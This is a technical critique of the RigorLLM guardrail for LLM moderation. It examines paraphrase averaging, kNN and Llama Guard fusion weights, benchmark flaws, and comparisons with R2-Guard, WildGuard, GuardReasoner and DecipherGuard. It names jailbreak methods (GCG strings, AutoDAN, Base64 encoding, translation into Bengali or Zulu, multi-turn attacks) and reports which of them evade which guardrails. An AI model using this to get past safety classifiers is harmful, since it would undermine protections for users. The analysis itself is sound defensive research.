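Suppose a classifier gives an attacked prompt a harmfulness score of 0.07 and gives each of three paraphrases 0.80. The average of the four scores is 0.62, enough to flag the prompt at a threshold of 0.5. Averaging can also let through a harmful prompt that the classifier scored correctly. If the original scores 0.90 but three bland summaries score 0.30 each, the average is 0.45 and the prompt passes.

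Pinneri and Louizos found a related problem in training, where guard models trained to match the mean score of a set of paraphrases drifted toward "safe" and lost accuracy. They did not test averaging during classification, as RigorLLM does, which appears to help only in ordinary moderation. Removing the rewriting step lowered RigorLLM's F1 from 0.791 to 0.723, below the 0.738 of Llama Guard alone, but did not change HDR under any of the four attacks.

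More variants helped a little more. In the preprint, Yuan and colleagues report AUPRC on the OpenAI Moderation Dataset for different numbers of variants:

| Variants per prompt | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.832 |
| 1 | 0.836 |
| 3 | 0.841 |
| 5 | 0.842 |
| 7 | 0.845 |
| 9 | 0.848 |

The main experiments used three. Going from three to nine raises AUPRC by 0.007 but means classifying ten texts instead of four.

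RigorLLM attaches the safe suffix before the rewriting, which may limit the suffix's effect because a good summary might drop it along with the adversarial string. With three rewritten variants, only the unrewritten text, one of four, is certain to contain the suffix.

Paraphrasing is less promising against jailbreaks in fluent language, such as a request wrapped in a fictional story. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found in *Breaking the Assumptions* that these attacks violate an assumption behind paraphrase-based smoothing of chat models, because their persuasive framing is part of the meaning that a paraphrase preserves.

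### Running time

RigorLLM takes 1.02 seconds per prompt with three variants on a single NVIDIA A6000 Ada graphics card, and 0.96 seconds without kNN. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the system is efficient because kNN adds so little time. But kNN reuses a model that RigorLLM runs anyway, so it was unlikely to add much. Writing the variants and running Llama Guard on four texts take longer, and timing Llama Guard alone on the original prompt would have shown how much these steps add. The figures also don't show how the time grows with longer prompts, more variants or many simultaneous users.

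The 1.02-second running time does not include the search for the suffix. Both versions of the paper describe the search as a test-time step, but the ICML version adds that the suffix is optimized offline. Only offline optimization fits the running time, since thousands of GCG steps could not finish within a second.

### Averaging and fusion

For each version $s_i$ of a prompt $s$, kNN produces a list of probabilities $q_{\text{knn}}(s_i)$, one for each category. Llama Guard's list, $q_{\text{llm}}(s_i)$, contains its probability for each harmful category and assigns the remainder to the benign one. With $s_0$ as the original prompt plus safe suffix and $s_1$ to $s_m$ as the variants, the printed formulas are

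$$p_{\text{knn}}(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=0}^{m} q_{\text{knn}}(s_i), \qquad p_{\text{llm}}(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=0}^{m} q_{\text{llm}}(s_i)$$

The fusion weight α then sets kNN's share of the result:

$$p(s) = \alpha \, p_{\text{knn}}(s) + (1 - \alpha) \, p_{\text{llm}}(s)$$

The formulas for the averages appear to contain an error, because each sum has $m + 1$ terms but is divided by $m$. With three variants the probabilities add up to 1.33, and with none the formula divides by zero. The error is probably only in the text. If the code has the same error, three variants would raise every score by a third, and a threshold of 0.5 would be equivalent to one of 0.375. That would change F1 but not AUPRC, which depends only on the ranking, and removing the variants did affect F1 much more than AUPRC. Yuan and colleagues have released their code, so readers can check whether it has the error.

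RigorLLM can name a prompt's category by picking the one with the highest fused probability, or classify the prompt as safe or unsafe by adding up the probabilities of all harmful categories and comparing the total with a threshold. The two verdicts can differ. If the benign category has a probability of 0.40 and three harmful categories have 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the most likely category is benign, but the harmful total is 0.60, so the prompt is unsafe at a threshold of 0.5.

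The category verdict also requires both classifiers to use the same categories. Llama Guard has six by default and kNN has 20 harmful ones, and Yuan and colleagues do not explain how they matched the two sets. The binary verdict avoids this problem because it needs only the totals.

### How the weight changes the verdict

In the preprint, Yuan and colleagues used a different α for each test set: 0.23 for the OpenAI Moderation Dataset, 0.87 for ToxicChat and 0.5 for AdvBench. The ICML version says they chose α and k by grid search for the best performance, but doesn't give the values or the data used for the search.

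The attacked prompt that kNN scored at 0.938 and Llama Guard at 0.073 shows how much this choice matters. With the safe suffix, the figures rose to 1.0 and 0.202. Ignoring paraphrases, the fused score at α = 0.23 without the suffix is 0.23 × 0.938 + 0.77 × 0.073 = 0.27. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| α | Test set | Fused score without the suffix | Fused score with the suffix |
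|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | OpenAI Moderation Dataset | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | AdvBench | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.87 | ToxicChat | 0.83 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.5, RigorLLM would miss this prompt with the weight used for the OpenAI data and catch it with either of the other two weights. The suffix raises the score with all three weights but doesn't change the verdict, which would happen only for α between about 0.37 and 0.49.

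The suffix's effect on Llama Guard is also smaller than it may look from the rise in probability from 0.073 to 0.202. In the raw scores behind those probabilities, "safe" was 2.5 points ahead of "unsafe" before the suffix was added and 1.4 points ahead after. The kNN change from 0.938 to 1.0 corresponds to one more harmful text among the 16 neighbors.

When α is low, the total cannot reach 0.5 without Llama Guard. At α = 0.23, even a kNN probability of 1 contributes only 0.23, so Llama Guard's probability must be at least 0.35. At α = 0.87, a kNN probability above 0.57 is enough on its own, while Llama Guard can contribute at most 0.13 and cannot bring the total to 0.5 without kNN.

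A weighted average also treats the two probabilities as being on the same scale. Since guard models are poorly calibrated under attack, a confident "safe" from Llama Guard can influence the result more than it should. Liu and colleagues explored ways to recalibrate such models after training, and applying one of these methods before combining the probabilities might reduce the need for such different weights.

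### Fusion compared with giving the model a hint

The dialog rails in NeMo Guardrails combine kNN with a language model without averaging their outputs. They use kNN to find stored examples similar to the user's message and include them in the language model's prompt. The model then classifies the message by describing it with a short standard phrase, and the system refuses if the phrase belongs to a harmful type.

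Yuan and colleagues tried this arrangement with 200 AdvBench examples as the stored data. In the case they present, kNN correctly matched a prompt containing an adversarial string to "ask about misinformation". The language model received that match as a hint, but its input also included the adversarial string. It labeled the message "ask for task", and the attack succeeded.

They argue from this that a guardrail should combine the two predictions numerically. A single case cannot show how often hints fail, but the mechanism is plausible because an adversarial string can affect how a model uses a hint but cannot change a fixed weight. At a weight of α = 0.23, however, Llama Guard's prediction would still outweigh kNN's in the worked example, even if all 16 neighbors were harmful.

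## How RigorLLM compared with Llama Guard, the OpenAI moderation API and others

In ordinary moderation, Yuan and colleagues report higher scores for RigorLLM than for any competitor. The lead is large on ToxicChat and small on the OpenAI Moderation Dataset:

| System | OpenAI data, AUPRC | OpenAI data, F1 | ToxicChat, AUPRC | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RigorLLM | 0.841 | 0.791 | 0.869 | 0.749 |
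| Llama Guard | 0.816 | 0.738 | 0.798 | 0.609 |
| NeMo Guardrails | – | 0.579 | – | 0.513 |
| Perspective API | 0.757 | 0.695 | 0.636 | 0.267 |
| OpenAI API | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.716 | 0.221 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the ToxicChat result as a 23% improvement in F1 over the best competitor. The 23% is a relative increase, from Llama Guard's 0.609 to RigorLLM's 0.749, which is a gain of 14 percentage points. The gain in AUPRC is 7 points.

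On the OpenAI data, the closest competitor is OpenAI's own API, which RigorLLM beats by 2.6 points in F1 and 0.5 points in AUPRC. These margins are small for a test with 522 harmful prompts. Yuan and colleagues give no error bars, but a recall of about 0.79 on that many prompts has a standard error of 1.8 points.

### Familiar data and tuned settings

RigorLLM's stored examples include texts from both datasets. Meta trained Llama Guard on its own labeled conversations, so RigorLLM's examples were much closer to the test prompts than Llama Guard's training data was.

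Later experiments suggest how much familiar data can help. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) introduce ARBITER, a guardrail that generates arguments for both a safe and an unsafe reading of a prompt before deciding. They trained one version on ToxicChat and two on other datasets, then tested all three on ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 of 82.3%, compared with 71.8% and 68.0% for the others. That gap of 10 to 14 points is about as large as RigorLLM's lead over Llama Guard. RigorLLM looks up its ToxicChat examples instead of training on them, so it may have benefited less.

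*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) reports a similar pattern for ToxicChat-T5, a small classifier trained on ToxicChat. Its AUPRC on ToxicChat was 0.885, compared with 0.698 for Llama Guard. On the OpenAI data, both scored about 0.79.

The source of the ToxicChat gain is unknown because Yuan and colleagues ran their component-by-component tests only on the OpenAI data and AdvBench. The stored ToxicChat records are a plausible source, since kNN had 87% of the weight on that dataset in the preprint. Yuan and colleagues could have measured the records' effect by removing them and repeating the test.

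Another problem is that RigorLLM used a different value of that weight for each test set, chosen by a grid search on data the paper does not specify. If the search used the test prompts, each reported score is the best of many attempts and probably too high. Using separate validation data would avoid this, but RigorLLM would still have been tuned to each dataset, while the OpenAI and Perspective APIs were run at a default threshold.

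### The effect of the threshold

Yuan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 to calculate F1 for the OpenAI and Perspective APIs, but they do not state the threshold for RigorLLM. On ToxicChat, the OpenAI API ranked toxic prompts fairly well, with an AUPRC of 0.716, but its F1 was only 0.221 because 0.5 was a poor threshold for separating them from other prompts.

The AUPRC makes it possible to calculate how much a better threshold would have helped. Suppose that no threshold gives an F1 above $F$. Precision can never exceed 1, and once recall $R$ passes $F/(2-F)$, there is a lower limit:

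$$\text{precision} \le \frac{F R}{2R - F}$$

If the highest F1 at any threshold were $F = 0.56$, the area under the precision-recall curve could be at most 0.708. The API's area was 0.716, so some threshold must give it an F1 above 0.56. By the same calculation, the Perspective API could have reached an F1 of at least 0.49 instead of 0.267.

A better threshold would therefore cut the 53-point gap between RigorLLM and the OpenAI API on ToxicChat by at least 34 points. An operator would need labeled prompts to find that threshold, but RigorLLM needs them too. AUPRC is the fairer comparison here, and by that measure RigorLLM leads the API by 15 points.

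### Detection under attack

The jailbreak test produced much larger differences. The table gives HDR on 100 AdvBench requests, first unaltered and then under each attack:

| System | No attack | First ready-made GCG string | Second ready-made GCG string | GCG string optimized on Vicuna | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RigorLLM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
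| NeMo Guardrails | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI API, threshold 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI API, threshold 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

RigorLLM missed one prompt in the whole table. Llama Guard's score fell from 0.84 on the unaltered requests to between 0.65 and 0.79 on the altered ones. NeMo Guardrails did better than Llama Guard on the unaltered requests but lost up to half of its detections on the altered ones.

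The OpenAI API flagged only 6% of the requests before any attack, so its low scores are little evidence of how well it resists jailbreaks. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low rate to the API's categories, which don't cover crimes such as hacking or fraud. Many AdvBench requests are for help with such crimes.

Categories may be only part of the explanation. Kang and Li also tested OpenAI's moderation system on unaltered AdvBench requests with a threshold of 0.5, and it flagged 64.5% of them. They do not discuss the difference from the earlier 6%.

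At the lower threshold, adding the first GCG string raised the Perspective API's detection rate from 0.38 to 0.72, so an adversarial string can make a prompt look more harmful to a classifier that the attacker did not target. The same may have happened with RigorLLM, but its score on the unaltered requests was already perfect and could not have risen.

### Limits of the jailbreak test

Yuan and colleagues report no test with the same attack strings attached to harmless requests. A system that blocked every prompt ending in strange text would score 100% under the GCG attacks, but it would also block some legitimate users, such as those who paste in code or garbled text.

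With only 100 requests, a perfect score also doesn't rule out a small miss rate. If RigorLLM's true miss rate is $p$, the chance of detecting all 100 requests is $(1-p)^{100}$, so a system that misses 3% of such requests would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. For the string with one miss, a system with a miss rate of about 4.7% would do at least that well equally often. Combining the four attacks into 400 trials would narrow the range of plausible miss rates less than it seems, because all four use the same 100 requests.

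These limits apply only to requests like those in AdvBench. RigorLLM also stores the harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, and Yuan and colleagues do not report checking these against AdvBench for duplicates or close paraphrases. Any overlap would make the test easier for kNN, since a test request's nearest neighbor could be nearly identical to it.

Yuan and colleagues present RigorLLM as a guardrail for both inputs and outputs, but they never test it on a chatbot's answers to users. Those answers can be harmful even when the prompt looks innocent, and they are usually longer than the instructions RigorLLM stores. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks might defeat the system, but leave this to future research.

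### Changes between the preprint and the ICML version

Yuan and colleagues give identical scores for ordinary moderation in both versions. For the fourth attack, they replaced the preprint's string aimed at Llama Guard with AutoDAN:

| System | Preprint, string aimed at Llama Guard | ICML version, AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, threshold 0.5 | 0.03 in one table, 0.02 in another | 0.03 |
| OpenAI API, threshold 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
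| Perspective API, threshold 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard | 0 in one table, 0.82 in another | 0.65 |
| RigorLLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The preprint gives two incompatible figures for Llama Guard under attack. A score of 0 means that the string defeated it completely, while 0.82 is close to the 0.84 it scored without any attack. In the main comparison, the scores for NeMo Guardrails and the OpenAI API stayed the same when the attack changed. Yuan and colleagues do not explain either point.

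Both versions summarize RigorLLM's detection rate as 33% higher than Llama Guard's, although Llama Guard's average over the four attacks rose from 0.56 to 0.73 between versions. The ICML figures for those attacks give a difference of 27 percentage points, or 37% in relative terms.

The preprint also includes a variant called RigorLLM-A, which uses OpenAI's categories for its stored and generated examples. It performed about as well as the OpenAI API on sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, and better on the remaining categories. The variant makes the comparison by category fairer, because RigorLLM's usual categories do not match the dataset's. The ICML version omits the variant.

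### R2-Guard and repeat measurements

Bo Li, a co-author of RigorLLM, later developed R2-Guard with Mintong Kang. R2-Guard collects scores for each category of harm from several existing guardrails, including Llama Guard and the OpenAI API, and combines them using logical rules. Under one rule, self-harm content is unsafe, and under another, instructions for self-harm are a kind of self-harm content. Each of the 52 rules has a weight $w_i$.

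R2-Guard considers every possible assignment $\mu$ of true or false to the categories and to the overall label "unsafe". The score of an assignment is

$$F(\mu \mid x) = \prod_j P(\mu_j \mid x) \times \exp\Big(\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{rules satisfied by } \mu} w_i\Big)$$

The product measures how well the assignment fits the guardrails' scores, and the exponential is larger when the assignment is more consistent with the rules. The probability that a prompt is unsafe is the share of the total score from assignments where "unsafe" is true.

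Suppose the guardrails give self-harm a probability of 0.45 and "unsafe" 0.48, and the only rule is that self-harm implies "unsafe", with a weight of 1. The rule penalizes the one combination where self-harm is true and "unsafe" is false. This raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.48 to 0.56, enough to flag the prompt at a threshold of 0.5. RigorLLM's weighted average could not do this, because an average of two scores below 0.5 is also below 0.5.

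Kang and Li report an AUPRC of about 0.93 for R2-Guard on the OpenAI data and 0.91 on ToxicChat. They did not test RigorLLM, even though they used the same two datasets and AdvBench. They call it a "KNN guardrail", which leaves out its use of Llama Guard's verdict, and group it with systems that learn only from labeled data.

They did retest three of RigorLLM's competitors, and their AUPRC figures differ from the earlier ones:

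| System | OpenAI data, Yuan and colleagues | OpenAI data, Kang and Li | ToxicChat, Yuan and colleagues | ToxicChat, Kang and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 0.836 | 0.870 | 0.716 | 0.617 |
| Perspective API | 0.757 | 0.787 | 0.636 | 0.499 |
| Llama Guard | 0.816 | 0.788 | 0.798 | 0.698 |

On the OpenAI data, the API's score rose by 0.034 between the two papers, to 0.870. That rise is about seven times RigorLLM's lead over the API in the earlier paper, and it puts the API above RigorLLM's 0.841, so it is uncertain which system performs better. On ToxicChat, all three competitors scored at least 0.099 lower in the later paper, possibly because the test set had a smaller share of toxic prompts, which lowers precision.

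GCG strings alone may not be enough to test a guardrail against jailbreaks. In a July 2024 preprint, also titled *R2-Guard*, Kang and Li (2024) report that R2-Guard detected every AdvBench request with the two universal GCG strings or a string optimized on Vicuna, much as RigorLLM had. It missed many when attackers repeatedly rewrote their prompts in response to feedback, although some rewritten prompts may no longer have been harmful.

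### Guardrails in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues classify RigorLLM as a jailbreak guardrail that checks only inputs and alters them before judging, but they did not test it. The evaluations described below, by Kang and Li, by Islam and colleagues, and by the developers of DecipherGuard, also have no results for RigorLLM, so they neither confirm nor contradict the original findings.

Wang and colleagues' tests include newer competitors to RigorLLM. The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts that got past three guardrails when they checked only the prompt. WildGuard is a fine-tuned guard model from 2024, and GuardReasoner, from 2025, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The DrAttack jailbreak splits a request into innocent-looking parts, and ActorAttack spreads it over several turns of a conversation.

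| Attack | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 2% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 2% | 1% |
| DrAttack | 84% | 50% | 36% |
| Requests translated into Bengali | 95% | 80% | 35% |
| ActorAttack | 97% | 76% | 74% |
| Average of nine attacks | 70% | 35% | 28% |

By 2025, a single fine-tuned model could stop nearly all GCG and AutoDAN prompts without a nearest-neighbor classifier or a safe suffix. The attack strings differ from those in the RigorLLM test, so the scores are not directly comparable. Translated requests, requests split into parts and conversations with several turns were harder to stop, and Yuan and colleagues tested none of these.

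GuardReasoner and WildGuard were better at detection, but both had relatively high false positive rates on harmless prompts. The highest rate was 22.1%, for a version of the SelfDefend guardrail on questions that sound harmful but are not. GuardReasoner also added one of the longest delays, while most of the guardrails added no more than about half a second.

A guardrail can also stop many prompts without making the whole system much safer, because the chat model already refuses some of them. Without a guardrail, the nine attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B 23.7% of the time on average. Llama Guard reduced this only to 22.7% when it checked prompts, and GuardReasoner reduced it to 13.5%.

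Meta has since released new versions of Llama Guard, but unusual formats remained difficult for an 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama 3. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, tested it on 18,790 prompts made with ten jailbreak methods, including Base64 encoding, a simple cipher and translation into Zulu. It caught 57.65% of them, the most of any existing guardrail they tested. Adding a decoding step and fine-tuning a small set of extra weights to recognize jailbreaks raised detection to 92.09%. Fine-tuning alone raised it to 91.67%.

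Encoded requests would be a hard test for RigorLLM. Its kNN classifier depends on harmful requests having similar embeddings, and a request in Base64 may have a very different embedding from the same request in English. The paraphrasing step would help only if the language model decoded the text.

On ordinary moderation, the ranking of current systems depends heavily on the dataset. Islam and colleagues give these F1 scores, using for each dataset the version of ARBITER trained on it:

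| System | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 37.8% | 12.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 77.3% | 76.8% | – |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 83.1% | 89.0% | 74.8% |
| ARBITER | 87.2% | 89.1% | 82.3% |

The OpenAI API scores 61.4% on ToxicChat, far above the 22.1% that Yuan and colleagues measured, but its score on WildGuardMix is very low. GuardReasoner's 74.8% and RigorLLM's 0.749 are not directly comparable, though nearly equal, because RigorLLM's test had about three times ToxicChat's overall share of toxic prompts. If RigorLLM's precision and recall were both 0.749, it wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless prompts. If only 7.1% of the prompts were toxic, as in ToxicChat overall, the same error rates would lower its precision to 0.44 and its F1 to about 0.56.
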